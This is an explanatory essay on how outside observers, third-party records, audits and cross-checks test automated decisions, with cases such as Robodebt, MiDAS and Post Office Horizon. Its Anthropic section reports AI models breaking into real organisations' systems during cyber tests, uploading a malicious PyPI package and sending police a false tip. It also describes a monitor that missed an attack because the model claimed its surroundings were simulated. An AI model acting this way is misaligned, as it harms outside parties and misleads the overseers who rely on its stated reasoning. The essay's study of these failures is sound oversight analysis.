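# Outside observers and third-party records as checks on consequential automated decisions

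## What internal review, outside observers and third-party records are

Public agencies, insurers, transport companies and online platforms use software to make or prepare decisions about people, such as who must repay a benefit, which treatment a policy covers and whose account to close. The *operator* is the organisation that runs such a system and answers for its decisions. When somebody disputes a decision, the operator can check it with its own staff and data. Outside observers, independent auditors and records from other sources allow a check that does not start from what the operator already has on file.

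An invented case shows how internal review and third-party records can disagree. A woman who works part-time in a bakery receives a housing benefit that falls as her earnings rise. The benefits agency's software imports wage data from employers each month. In March the import runs twice, so her file lists two wage payments of £920 where the bakery reported one. The software calculates from the file that she earned £1,840 and was overpaid £410 in benefit. She objects, and a caseworker opens the file, finds both payments, redoes the sum and confirms the debt. Her bank statement for March lists only one payment of £920 from the bakery.

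The caseworker carried out an *internal review*, a check of a decision by the operator's own staff or systems. It was also a *closed review*, because she used only records that the agency had made and held. Her arithmetic was right, but the error was in the numbers she was adding, so she could not have found it by redoing the sum more carefully. If she had phoned the bakery, the review would still have been internal but no longer closed. Real benefit systems have failed in much the same way, but the source of the error is easier to see in this invented case.

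The bank statement is a *third-party record*, meaning a record that someone other than the operator made or holds. Payslips, medical charts and another company's server logs are also third-party records. The *record holder* is whoever has custody of a record and so can show, withhold, change or delete it. The agency is the record holder for the file, and the bank is the record holder for the account ledger. Comparing the two lists of March payments is a *cross-check*, a case-by-case comparison of the operator's records with records from another source. It has to go case by case because the agency's total for all claimants could look plausible even with this woman's duplicate payment in it.

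### Four questions to ask of any record

How much weight a record can bear depends on who made it, who holds it, who can change it and who can read it.

| Question | The agency's file | The bank statement |
|---|---|---|
| Who made it? | The agency's software, from data the bakery sent | The bank, as it processed payments |
| Who holds it? | The agency | The bank; the woman has a copy |
| Who can change it? | Agency staff and software; the woman can only ask for a correction | The bank; the woman could alter her copy, but not the bank's ledger |
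| Who can read it? | Agency staff; the woman, as far as the rules let her | The bank and the woman; the agency, if she shows it or the law gives it access |

Financial auditors already work with a version of these questions. *AS 1105* is the evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. Under that standard, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence obtained indirectly, and originals are better than copies. *AS 1105* also states that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, and having a second and a third caseworker read the same file would have added only more evidence of the same type.

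The maker and the holder of a record are often different people. The wage entry in the file came from the bakery, but the agency processed and duplicated it, so what the caseworker saw was the agency's own product. A recent addition to the PCAOB standard covers this situation. When a company gives its auditor electronic information that came from elsewhere, the auditor should find out where the company got it and what the company did to it before passing it on. The auditor should then test whether the company modified the information, or test the controls that would have prevented or caught a modification. For the agency, that would mean tracing the two entries back to what the bakery sent.

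The woman's copy of her statement deserves the same suspicion, because she has money at stake and a digital document is easy to edit. Auditors avoid this problem through *confirmation*, which a notice in the Federal Register (2023) describes as sending a request directly to a party that can confirm the item, such as a bank. The agency could do the same with her consent or a legal power.

Even a genuine bank statement can mislead. The bakery might have paid a second £920 in cash or into another account. A payment that arrives in March may be for work done in February, and a bank sees take-home pay where the benefit rules may count pay before tax. In each case the bank's record is accurate but does not show exactly what the agency has to decide. Outside records can also be wrong, because payroll clerks make typing errors too. The PCAOB's staff guidance *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability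 of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources* (2021) therefore has auditors weigh the relevance and reliability of outside information together. When two sources conflict, *AS 1105* requires the auditor to do the work needed to resolve the conflict and to consider what it means for the rest of the audit. The bank statement does not settle the woman's case by itself, but it gives the agency reason to ring the bakery and to ask whose wages the March import also doubled.

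### When an observation counts as evidence

Some facts go unrecorded unless someone is there to write them down. An *outside observer* is a person from outside the operator who sees a process at first hand and documents it at the time. Suppose an adviser from a housing charity spends a morning at the agency, with permission, watching caseworkers review disputed debts. She can record how they carry out the reviews, which no bank statement could show. If she says afterwards that "they never check anything", the agency can easily dismiss her claim. It is harder to dismiss notes stating that she watched eleven reviews, in the order they came up, and that no caseworker opened a document from outside the file.

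The observer's notes should carry her name so that other people can question her and take her interests into account. Writing them at the time records what she saw before anyone knows which details will matter. Stating her method, which was to take cases as they came, lets readers judge whether she picked the worst ones and lets someone else repeat the exercise. She also needs to take a copy of the notes with her. If she types them into the agency's system and keeps no copy, the agency becomes the record holder and controls her account of it.

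Observation has limits, even when the notes are good. *AS 1105* points out that it covers only the moment when it takes place, and that people may work differently because someone is watching. Someone who observes eleven reviews on one morning learns little about the rest of the year. Asking staff provides even weaker evidence. Under the same standard, questions to a company's own staff are never enough on their own to support a conclusion that a control works, so a manager's assurance that caseworkers always look at payslips still needs to be tested.

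### First-, second- and third-party audits

An auditor tests claims. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) quotes the international definition of an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering evidence and judging it against set criteria. Unlike an observer, who may simply describe what happens, an auditor needs a standard to compare it with.

By convention audits come in three types, according to who does the examining:

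- In a *first-party audit* an organisation examines itself. ANSI notes that it may use outside consultants who act on its behalf, so an unfamiliar letterhead does not make an audit independent.
- In a *second-party audit* a customer, or another party with an interest in the organisation, does the examining or sends someone to do it. The benefits agency would be conducting one if it inspected the firm that sold it the software.
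- In a *third-party audit* the examiner is an independent body. ERA, the European Union Agency for Railways, gives certification organisations and government agencies as examples in its glossary.

A *third-party auditor*, then, is neither the operator nor its customer, and tests the operator's claims against a stated standard.

Writers on AI do not follow this scheme. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, reserve "third-party" for researchers who investigate a system without the company's knowledge or approval, and call the firms that companies hire "external" auditors. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey that catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations in or near the field, found that AI audits are so poorly defined that it is hard to verify a claim to have passed one, whoever did the audit. It is safer to ignore the label and ask who chose the auditor, what the auditor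 could see and who decided what to publish.

Internal auditors can question engineers directly, and the company need not worry about trade secrets. Farley and Lansang credit an internal review at Amazon with halting a discriminatory résumé-screening system in 2015, but note that the company had no outside standard to meet and no duty to tell anyone. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a co-author of the 2023 survey, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?* that first-party auditors do not disclose the problems they find, second-party auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, and the third-party auditors who would publish have the least access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) see the same tension at the companies that build the most capable AI models, where insiders lack credibility and outsiders lack access. They propose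 giving independent auditors deep, secure access to non-public information.

### How little a summary tells an outsider

An outsider needs more than independence to check automated decisions. Suppose the benefits agency reports that internal review confirmed 97 per cent of disputed debts. The software could be accurate, or it could be inaccurate and the caseworkers could have read the same wrong entries. An independent auditor who receives only the percentage cannot tell which is true.

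In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied a related problem experimentally. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, which sort inputs into two classes, and simulated a dishonest developer who sometimes gave the auditor a classifier's answer to a different input from the one submitted. The auditor, itself a small neural network, had to tell honest answers from substituted ones. The researchers scored it by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen substituted answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

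An auditor given only the query and the final yes-or-no answer scored about 0.50. More queries and a larger network did not help, but more access did. Averaged over the other settings, access to the classifier's raw numerical score added 0.08, the layer of internal calculation nearest the output added a further 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. Access helped because a bare "yes" carries no trace of the question that produced it, just as the word "confirmed" on a case carries no trace of what the caseworker read. These were toy programs with five input values each, and the researchers chose the substitutions to be hard to spot, so the exact numbers will not carry over to a large commercial system.

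For another task in the same experiment, outputs were nearly sufficient. When the auditor had to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups, seeing the internals reduced its error by only 0.01 to 0.03, and extra queries usually helped more. The difference between group averages can be calculated from outputs alone. Similarly, the agency's decisions broken down by district might well expose uneven treatment, if the agency released the real ones. But they could not show whether the woman from the bakery owes £410, because checking that requires her wage record.

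### The argument of "Outsider Oversight"

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) set the agenda for much of the later discussion of AI audits. It notes that academics, journalists, regulators and campaigners had uncovered some of the most striking harms of automated systems, in fields from tenant screening to criminal justice, while policy proposals concentrated on audits that companies commission, pay for and control. One of its examples shows that official testers can miss harms too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was independent of the vendors, regularly tested face recognition software but did not measure differences between demographic groups until an outside audit called Gender Shades had done so. For years it had missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

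Raji and colleagues then compared audit schemes in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields on five features:

- how the scheme selects its targets and sets the scope
- how independent the auditors are
- what access and legal protection they have
- what professional standards bind them
- what has to happen after the audit

Every scheme gave auditors some means of access to confidential information. Outside examiners of AI mostly had none, which the paper calls the most significant vulnerability of AI auditing. Being hired did not guarantee access either. When HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, commissioned an audit, the auditor reviewed the documentation for one of its assessments but did not independently evaluate its data or models. The paper concludes that a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a first-party one if the company picks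 and pays the auditor, sets the scope and the access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

The paper's evidence on third-party records is encouraging where the outside source knows the facts. People whose banks and employers report their income to the US tax authority are far more likely to comply with tax law than people who report it themselves. Voluntary complaints cover problems less evenly. Residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report bad street conditions to their city, so an agency that sends inspectors only where complaints come from will miss some of the worst streets.

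On this basis, the paper proposes a national system for reporting AI incidents, a board to oversee auditors, accreditation and a register of audit results. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, also calls for an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The 2022 paper acknowledges that its survey is selective and mainly American, and it regards internal audits as valuable but insufficient. It reviews the evidence on each design feature separately, although the features may depend on one another. It suggests, for example, that access may matter only when the auditor is also independent.

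## Why a review that relies on the operator's own records repeats its errors

The caseworker in the housing-benefit example confirmed a wrong debt because the only file she opened contained the duplicate wage payment. She and the software made a *shared error*, a mistake that occurs in both a decision and its review because both depend on the same data, assumption or incentive.

A shared assumption can cause the same problem as shared data, even when every figure is correct. Suppose the agency treats any wage that arrives in March as pay for March. The software applies that rule and the caseworker learned it in training, so a claimant whose employer paid her late for February gets the same wrong answer from both. Getting her bank statement would not help if the caseworker applied the same rule to it.

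Incentives also bias a review, though less visibly. A caseworker who must clear twenty disputes a day has a reason to accept the file as correct, and a manager whose budget depends on recovered debts has little reason to ask how she clears them so fast. The results can be skewed without anyone lying, because staff look twice at errors that cost the agency money and let through those that bring money in.

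Some events never enter the operator's records. If a claimant called in February to report a change in her hours and nobody logged the call, her file contains no report of the change, and a reviewer can easily take that gap as evidence against her.

### How often a decision and its review are both wrong

Basic probability gives a measure of how much shared errors weaken a review. Let p be the chance that the decision is wrong and q the chance that the review reaches the wrong answer on the same case. Let r be the correlation between the two errors. At r = 0 the errors are independent, and at r = 1 they always occur together. The chance that both are wrong is

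pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The first term multiplies the two probabilities, which gives the chance of both events if they are independent. Two 10 per cent chances, for example, give 1 per cent. The second term is the covariance, the amount by which the true joint probability differs from that product. The correlation r is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so multiplying r by that product gives the covariance. A yes-or-no event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)).

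When p and q are both 10 per cent, the square root comes to 0.09 and the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09r.

| Correlation of errors (r) | Decision and review both wrong | Share of wrong decisions the review catches | Share of all decisions the review confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% | 91% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 100% |

The reviewer has a 10 per cent error rate in every row, but the share of wrong decisions the review catches falls from nine in ten to none. The confirmation rate in the last column rises as the review becomes less useful, because a reviewer who makes exactly the software's mistakes never disagrees with it.

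An operator cannot work out r from its own files, because it would first have to know which decisions were wrong. To find that out, it needs a sample of cases checked against a source other than those files. The formula treats r as a single number, but errors may be independent for most claimants and almost perfectly correlated for one group, such as people with irregular pay. An average over all claimants would hide the high correlation in that group.

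### Robodebt: correct yearly totals, invented fortnights

Australia's Robodebt scheme miscalculated debts for people with irregular pay. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which administered welfare payments, started the scheme in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11. The scheme relied on *income averaging*, which takes a person's income for a longer period, such as the yearly figure held by the tax office, and spreads it evenly over the fortnights in that period. But benefit entitlement depended on what the person earned in each fortnight.

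A hypothetical worker earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefits with no earnings. She truthfully reports zero earnings for each fortnight on benefits, and the tax office correctly records A$26,000 for the year. Averaging spreads that total over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Under a simplified rule that reduces the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned, she would appear to owe A$6,500. Averaging also understates her earnings by A$13,000 for the fortnights when she was working, but she drew no benefit then, so the two errors do not cancel out.

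Rechecking the A$26,000 would not expose the error, because the total is right. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the public inquiry into the scheme, explained in The Conversation that the method in effect assumed stable earnings all year. That is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. A student who draws benefits until November and starts a job in January receives both benefits and wages in the same tax year.

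The tax figure was a third-party record, so Robodebt was not strictly a closed review. But the debt came from fortnightly figures that the department produced itself by dividing the tax figure. An outside record is useful only if it is as detailed as the decision requires, which here meant payslips or bank statements.

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how recipients had to disprove a debt, often by finding payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, although the department had the power to request or compel those documents. The organisation says this "effectively reversed the onus of proof". Recipients had less power than the department to get the evidence, and those whose old employers had closed might never be able to.

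Internal review did not fill the gap. The New Daily (2023) reported that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews of welfare payments in 2017, agreed at the inquiry that averaging could produce inaccurate debts. She also said there was a view within the department that staff could rely on tax office data when they could not contact an employer. By this account, which is testimony and not a finding, the people reviewing the debts had the same fallback as the people raising them.

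The inquiry, a Royal Commission led by former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. According to the commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, averaging as the department used it was inaccurate and unlawful. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". Her inquiry had far more evidence than a benefit recipient could draw on, including more than 958,000 documents from the government and evidence from 115 witnesses.

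Warnings had reached the government much earlier. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator, notes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against government decisions, had also questioned the legal basis. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the minister Bill Shorten dated the first of these rulings to 2016. He was attacking the previous government at the time, but the Commission's own account of the rulings is at least as critical.

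One tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against the department in 2017. According to the Commission's report, as quoted in The Canberra Times, the department did not appeal but "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", and it kept averaging. An appeal would have taken the cases to the tribunal's second tier, where they would have become public. By not appealing, the department corrected one person's debt but left the method in place for everyone else. The Commission found that this shielded the Department of Social Services, the ministry responsible for welfare policy, from bad publicity, though that does not prove this was the motive. Still, the departments had an incentive to accept individual losses quietly, and nothing in their internal reviews countered that incentive.

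### MiDAS: wages by the quarter, fraud by default

Michigan's unemployment agency had a similar problem with quarterly wage records. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), compared benefit claims with the wages employers reported every three months. Someone who worked for the first half of a quarter and claimed benefits for the second half could look as if she had earned wages while claiming.

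Unlike Robodebt, MiDAS also decided that people had committed fraud. The plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which a federal appeals court considered in 2019, alleged that the system sent claimants a questionnaire and automatically issued a fraud finding if they did not answer within ten days. Fraud depends on intent, and a wage table contains no information about intent. If the allegation is right, the software treated a claimant's failure to answer as the missing evidence of intent.

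Between late 2013 and mid-2015 the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). US Representative Sander Levin asked the state to re-examine cases that the computer had decided alone. Associated Press (2017) reported that the first re-examination covered 22,427 of them and found an error rate of 93 per cent. In January 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) extended the review to cases that the computer had flagged but agency staff had also handled.

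The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the final results in August, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Staff had reviewed 62,784 cases in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and nobody had appealed. They considered whether each claimant had been overpaid and, if so, whether the claimant had tried to commit fraud.

| How the agency first decided the case | Cases re-examined | Fraud findings reversed |
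|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency overturned 43,928 findings in total, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan. That is 70 per cent of the cases. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The 93 per cent and 85 per cent figures are compatible because the 93 per cent figure comes from the smaller, earlier batch.

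In these percentages, a reversal meant that the fraud finding was wrong, not that the claimant owed nothing. By the agency's account, most of these claimants had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. In other cases, the agency had counted quarterly wages that the person did not earn in the weeks of the claim. A May progress report from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) had found no overpayment in 5 per cent of the reversals up to then. The agency sorted the cases itself, so the distinction between an honest mistake and no mistake depends on its own judgement.

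The gap between 85 and 44 per cent is not a reliable measure of the benefit of having a human investigator, because the agency did not assign cases at random and the ones it sent to investigators may have been stronger to begin with. Still, the lower figure means that thousands of people were wrongly accused even when a person was involved in the process. By May 2017 the state had stopped letting the system issue fraud findings, and Associated Press (2017) reported that employees now investigated and decided them.

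Michigan also complicates the case against internal review, because the agency's own staff did the re-examination, although it took a congressman to start it. The staff succeeded where the original process had failed because they considered intent, which the computer had in effect presumed.

### Post Office Horizon: who could see the transactions, and who could change them

At the UK Post Office, the dispute was about whether the record itself was reliable. The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. The self-employed subpostmasters who ran most of the branches counted their cash and stock and compared the result with Horizon's figure. If Horizon showed more than they had, the Post Office generally held them liable for the difference, and it prosecuted hundreds of them for offences such as theft and false accounting.

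A cash count is a partial check on the figure on the screen. If the screen shows £20,000 and the drawer holds £17,000, either £3,000 is missing or the screen is wrong, and rereading the screen cannot settle which. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, a fault recorded a single £8,000 cash transfer four times, creating an apparent shortage of £24,000, and the branch had to show that this money had never existed.

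Subpostmasters had little evidence to show it. Fujitsu held the full transaction data and its own log of known errors. The Post Office could request extracts, while branches saw a limited set of reports. The Post Office also said publicly for years that nobody could alter a branch's transactions remotely. If that had been true, an unexplained entry would have pointed to somebody in the branch.

The Post Office wrongly claimed that Fujitsu, which supplied its Horizon accounting system, could not change branch data remotely. More than 500 subpostmasters sued, and Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence that staff there had made such changes. In *Bates v Post Office Ltd (No 6)*, decided in December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. He also found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls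 and had done so many times, and that the first version of the system was "not remotely robust". The Post Office had been checking Horizon's figures against Horizon's own records, and subpostmasters had no record of remote changes that their branch reports did not show.

In July 2025, the public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report, which covers the harm to the victims and their compensation. Williams concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original system could make errors, while the organisation maintained that its data was always accurate. He also reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. Parliament had already quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

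The courts had made the Post Office's position easier to defend. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal case in England and Wales to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, thought this burdensome and recommended repeal. After repeal, the courts presumed, under common law, that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence otherwise. This is a reasonable way to keep trials from stalling over proof that every till and breathalyser worked. But the defendant has to produce evidence of faults when the operator or its supplier holds the fault log, so the court risks relying on the same records as the operator.

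Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed in *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021) that the party relying on a computer should first disclose its known errors and how it manages them. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on the presumption that computers work correctly, and suggested leaving routine material, such as text messages and breathalyser readings, out of any reform. The call collected views but did not change the law, so the presumption remained in force after it closed.

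### The case for internal review, tested at Anthropic

These cases are all failures that became notorious, so they are poor evidence of how often internal review works. When a caseworker spots a duplicate payment and cancels the debt the same afternoon, no royal commission investigates it. The operator's staff know what the codes in the file mean, can open any record without a court order, and can stop a faulty system the day they find the fault. They can also correct every affected case at once, including those an appeal judge would never see because nobody appealed. Michigan's agency reversed 43,928 such findings.

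A recent case at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, shows both these strengths and their limits. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, during tests of hacking ability, its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In each test the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests.

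Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that a competitor's disclosure prompted the review. On 21 July, OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. Fortune (2026) also reported that the OpenAI incident prompted the review.

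The records were Anthropic's own transcripts, which log what a model wrote and did during a test. The company worked with Irregular to review 141,006 test runs. No outsider could have searched that much confidential material within a day of deciding to look, so speed and access are good reasons for internal review.

The transcripts of the first of the three incidents had existed since April. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have read the transcripts or the network logs more thoroughly, and that neither had known about the open connection. Everyone involved had assumed from the start that the tests were sealed, until information from another company's accident changed that.

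Outside records would not have raised the alarm sooner. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 real systems ran it. PyPI's automatic security checks caught this part of the attack and removed the package after about an hour, but this did not lead anyone to Anthropic's test.

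In September Anthropic reported that its AI-assisted search in July had also missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. The company found them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and was preparing to investigate. They recorded a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

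That search is much stronger than the first, but one of the company's own models did the second stage, and the September report gives a reason to be careful about that. Anthropic tested whether monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning would have caught the incidents, and found that it would have missed the PyPI attack. The model had repeatedly written, whether by mistake or as an excuse, that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true and classified the attack as harmless. Other monitors that Anthropic tested, including new ones that block actions as they happen, did catch the behaviour.

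Anthropic's staff also took the models' reasoning at face value at first. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, largely because the models had said they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that interpretation in September, after its researchers reran parts of the transcripts with the evidence altered. Stronger signs that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the PyPI model did until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their own statements, and attributed the mistake to its wish to disclose quickly. The first account was also more comfortable for the company, but Anthropic corrected it itself, with an experiment that outsiders could not have run on its unreleased models.

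In a letter of 2 September, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he had requested, so nobody outside the company could test its assurance that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attacks. He asked whether anyone had collected network logs, and whether the company could now say that the three incidents were the only ones. A week later Anthropic disclosed the fourth. It had said in July that it was withholding most transcripts to protect the organisations affected, and it published the one from the PyPI incident with the September report. Casar's question about network logs is a good one because they record the traffic that left the machine, while a transcript records what the model did and wrote.

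In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added several cases that the company considers much less severe. In one, on 18 July, a Claude model working through practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the police system flagged the message as spam and nobody forwarded it. The police had the tip with no name attached, and Anthropic had a transcript that explained it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, more than ten weeks after it was sent, and the police department called the delay "unacceptable".

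## How internal records are compared with outside ones

Checking the false tip in Philadelphia meant matching one message with one transcript, but a cross-check usually covers a whole list of events. Someone has to define what counts as an event, obtain two lists made by different people, match the entries, sort the mismatches by likely cause, resolve them with further evidence, and estimate how many events are missing from both lists.

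In a hypothetical example, a company runs delivery robots on a city's pavements and logs each collision between a robot and a pedestrian. City staff list the collisions they see in footage from cameras along the same streets. After a year, the company has listed 80 collisions and the city has listed 50, with 40 appearing on both lists.

### From a definition to a matched list

If a robot brushes a woman's coat, the city's staff may record a collision because they count any visible contact, while the company's software may ignore it because the bumper registered too little force. The two lists then differ even though neither contains a mistake. The two sides should therefore agree in writing on what counts as a collision and on which streets, dates and time zone they mean. They should do this before either sees the other's list, because afterwards each will know which definition makes its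 own figures look better.

The lists also have to come from separate observation. If the city's staff fill gaps in their list from the company's incident reports, the overlap grows and the company looks more thorough than it is. A copied entry looks like a confirmed one, but shared errors can reveal the copying. If both lists misspell the street name or give the same wrong time for a collision, one entry was probably copied from the other, or both were copied from the same newspaper story.

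Two organisations rarely use the same case numbers, so whoever matches their entries usually has to go by time and place. Because clocks drift, there is reason to accept entries that are a few minutes apart, but a wide time window produces *false matches*, pairs of entries that describe different events. If a larger operator logs 100 incidents a day at random times, and the matcher accepts any entry within five minutes either side, the chance of matching an unrelated outside event by accident is 1 − e^(−100 × 10/1,440), or about 50 per cent. With 30 seconds either side, the chance falls to about 7 per cent, but the matcher then misses every genuine pair in which one clock ran two minutes slow.

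Extra details such as the robot's number or its direction of travel make accidental pairs less likely. Whoever compares the lists can also shift one of them by exactly a week, so that the rush hours still line up, and run the matching again. Any pairs found this time are coincidences, and their number gives a rough upper limit on the accidental pairs in the original match.

In the robot example, 40 collisions appear only on the company's list and ten only on the city's. The company may have missed or hidden those ten, but there are other possible explanations.

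| Possible cause of a mismatch | Example | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different definitions | The city counted the brushed coat | The footage, judged by the agreed definition |
| Failed match | A camera's clock ran several minutes slow | Other events that both lists timed |
| Error on the outside list | The robot belonged to a rival company | Markings on the robot, or the rival's log |
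| Gap in coverage | The collision happened out of the cameras' view | A map of the cameras |
| Omission by the operator | A real collision has no entry in the company's log | Raw sensor data, or the pedestrian's medical record |

The person who settles a mismatch should preferably not know which list the entry came from, since people can easily demand more proof from a side they already distrust. Some cases will stay unresolved. Suppose the city recorded ten collisions that the company did not. If six are real omissions, two were only brushed coats and two remain unclear, the company missed between six and eight collisions, and a single figure would hide the two unresolved cases.

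### School-bus cameras and Waymo's software fix

A cross-check in Austin, Texas, used an unusually clear definition of a violation, because state law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its flashing red lights. The Austin school district's buses have cameras that film passing vehicles. In November 2025 the district wrote to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, that it had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the school year began. Five of them happened that month, after Waymo had told the district that it had updated its software.

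Neither Waymo nor its suppliers owned the cameras, so the footage did not depend on what the cars' software had recognised. A car that fails to recognise a stopped bus may also fail to log that it passed the bus illegally. Footage of one clear illegal pass after the update was enough to show that the problem continued.

The outside records were not enough to show that Waymo's update had achieved nothing. That would require knowing how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus before and after the change, including the times they waited properly. Waymo's driving logs are the natural source for that number. They are also a better place to look for the cause, because a video of a car passing a bus does not show what the car's software had detected.

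In December Waymo filed a software recall covering 3,067 vehicles with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, and reported that all of them had received the update by 17 November. This made the claim easier to test, because any pass filmed after that date would involve a car with the new software. The district went on recording passes, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own investigation.

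### Estimating what neither list caught

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and letting them go. They then catch a second batch and see what share of it carries a mark. The same reasoning works for two lists of events. If n1 is the number of events on the operator's list, n2 the number on the outside list and m the number on both, the estimated total is

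N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose all the entries in the robot example are genuine collisions. The company had logged 40 of the 50 the city saw, or 80 per cent. If it logged the same share of all collisions, its 80 entries are 80 per cent of the total, and N is 100. The two lists together contain 80 + 50 − 40 = 90 different collisions, so about 10 are on neither.

The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make a collision more likely to be on the other. In practice, both lists tend to include the same events. If a robot knocks someone over, the company's sensors register it and the city's staff notice it, but both may miss a light bump at dusk. The next table shows how much difference this can make, using a city with 200 collisions that would produce exactly the same two lists.

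| | Serious collisions | Minor collisions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| On the company's list | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| On the city's list | 44 | 6 | 50 |
| Expected on both | 39.6 | 0.4 | 40 |

The formula still gives 100, but the true total is 200, so 110 collisions are on neither list instead of 10. The city's list is a poor test of the company's because it consists mostly of serious collisions, which the company rarely misses. When both lists favour the same events, N is too low and is best read as a minimum.

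Separate estimates for serious and minor collisions would solve the problem in theory, since 72 × 44 / 39.6 is 80 and 8 × 6 / 0.4 is 120. In practice, the number of matches must be a whole number. With eight minor collisions on one list and six on the other, there would most likely be no matches, and the formula would require division by zero.

The estimate can also be too high. If the company's log works best on side streets and the city's cameras cover mainly the high street, fewer collisions appear on both lists, which raises N. Missed matches also raise the estimate. A matcher who overlooks eight of the 40 true pairs gets N = 80 × 50 / 32 = 125 and concludes that 27 collisions are missing from both lists. False matches make m too large and N too small. In the extreme case, the city copies all 50 of its entries from the company, so m is 50, N is 80, and the company's list appears to be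 complete.

### How many cases to sample

An operator that makes 200,000 decisions a year cannot check each one against an outside record, but a fairly small random sample can rule out a high error rate. If 5 per cent of decisions are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions are all correct is 0.95^n, which is 5.1 per cent for 58 decisions and 4.8 per cent for 59. So if an auditor checks 59 random decisions and finds no errors, she can rule out an error rate of 5 per cent or more at 95 per cent confidence.

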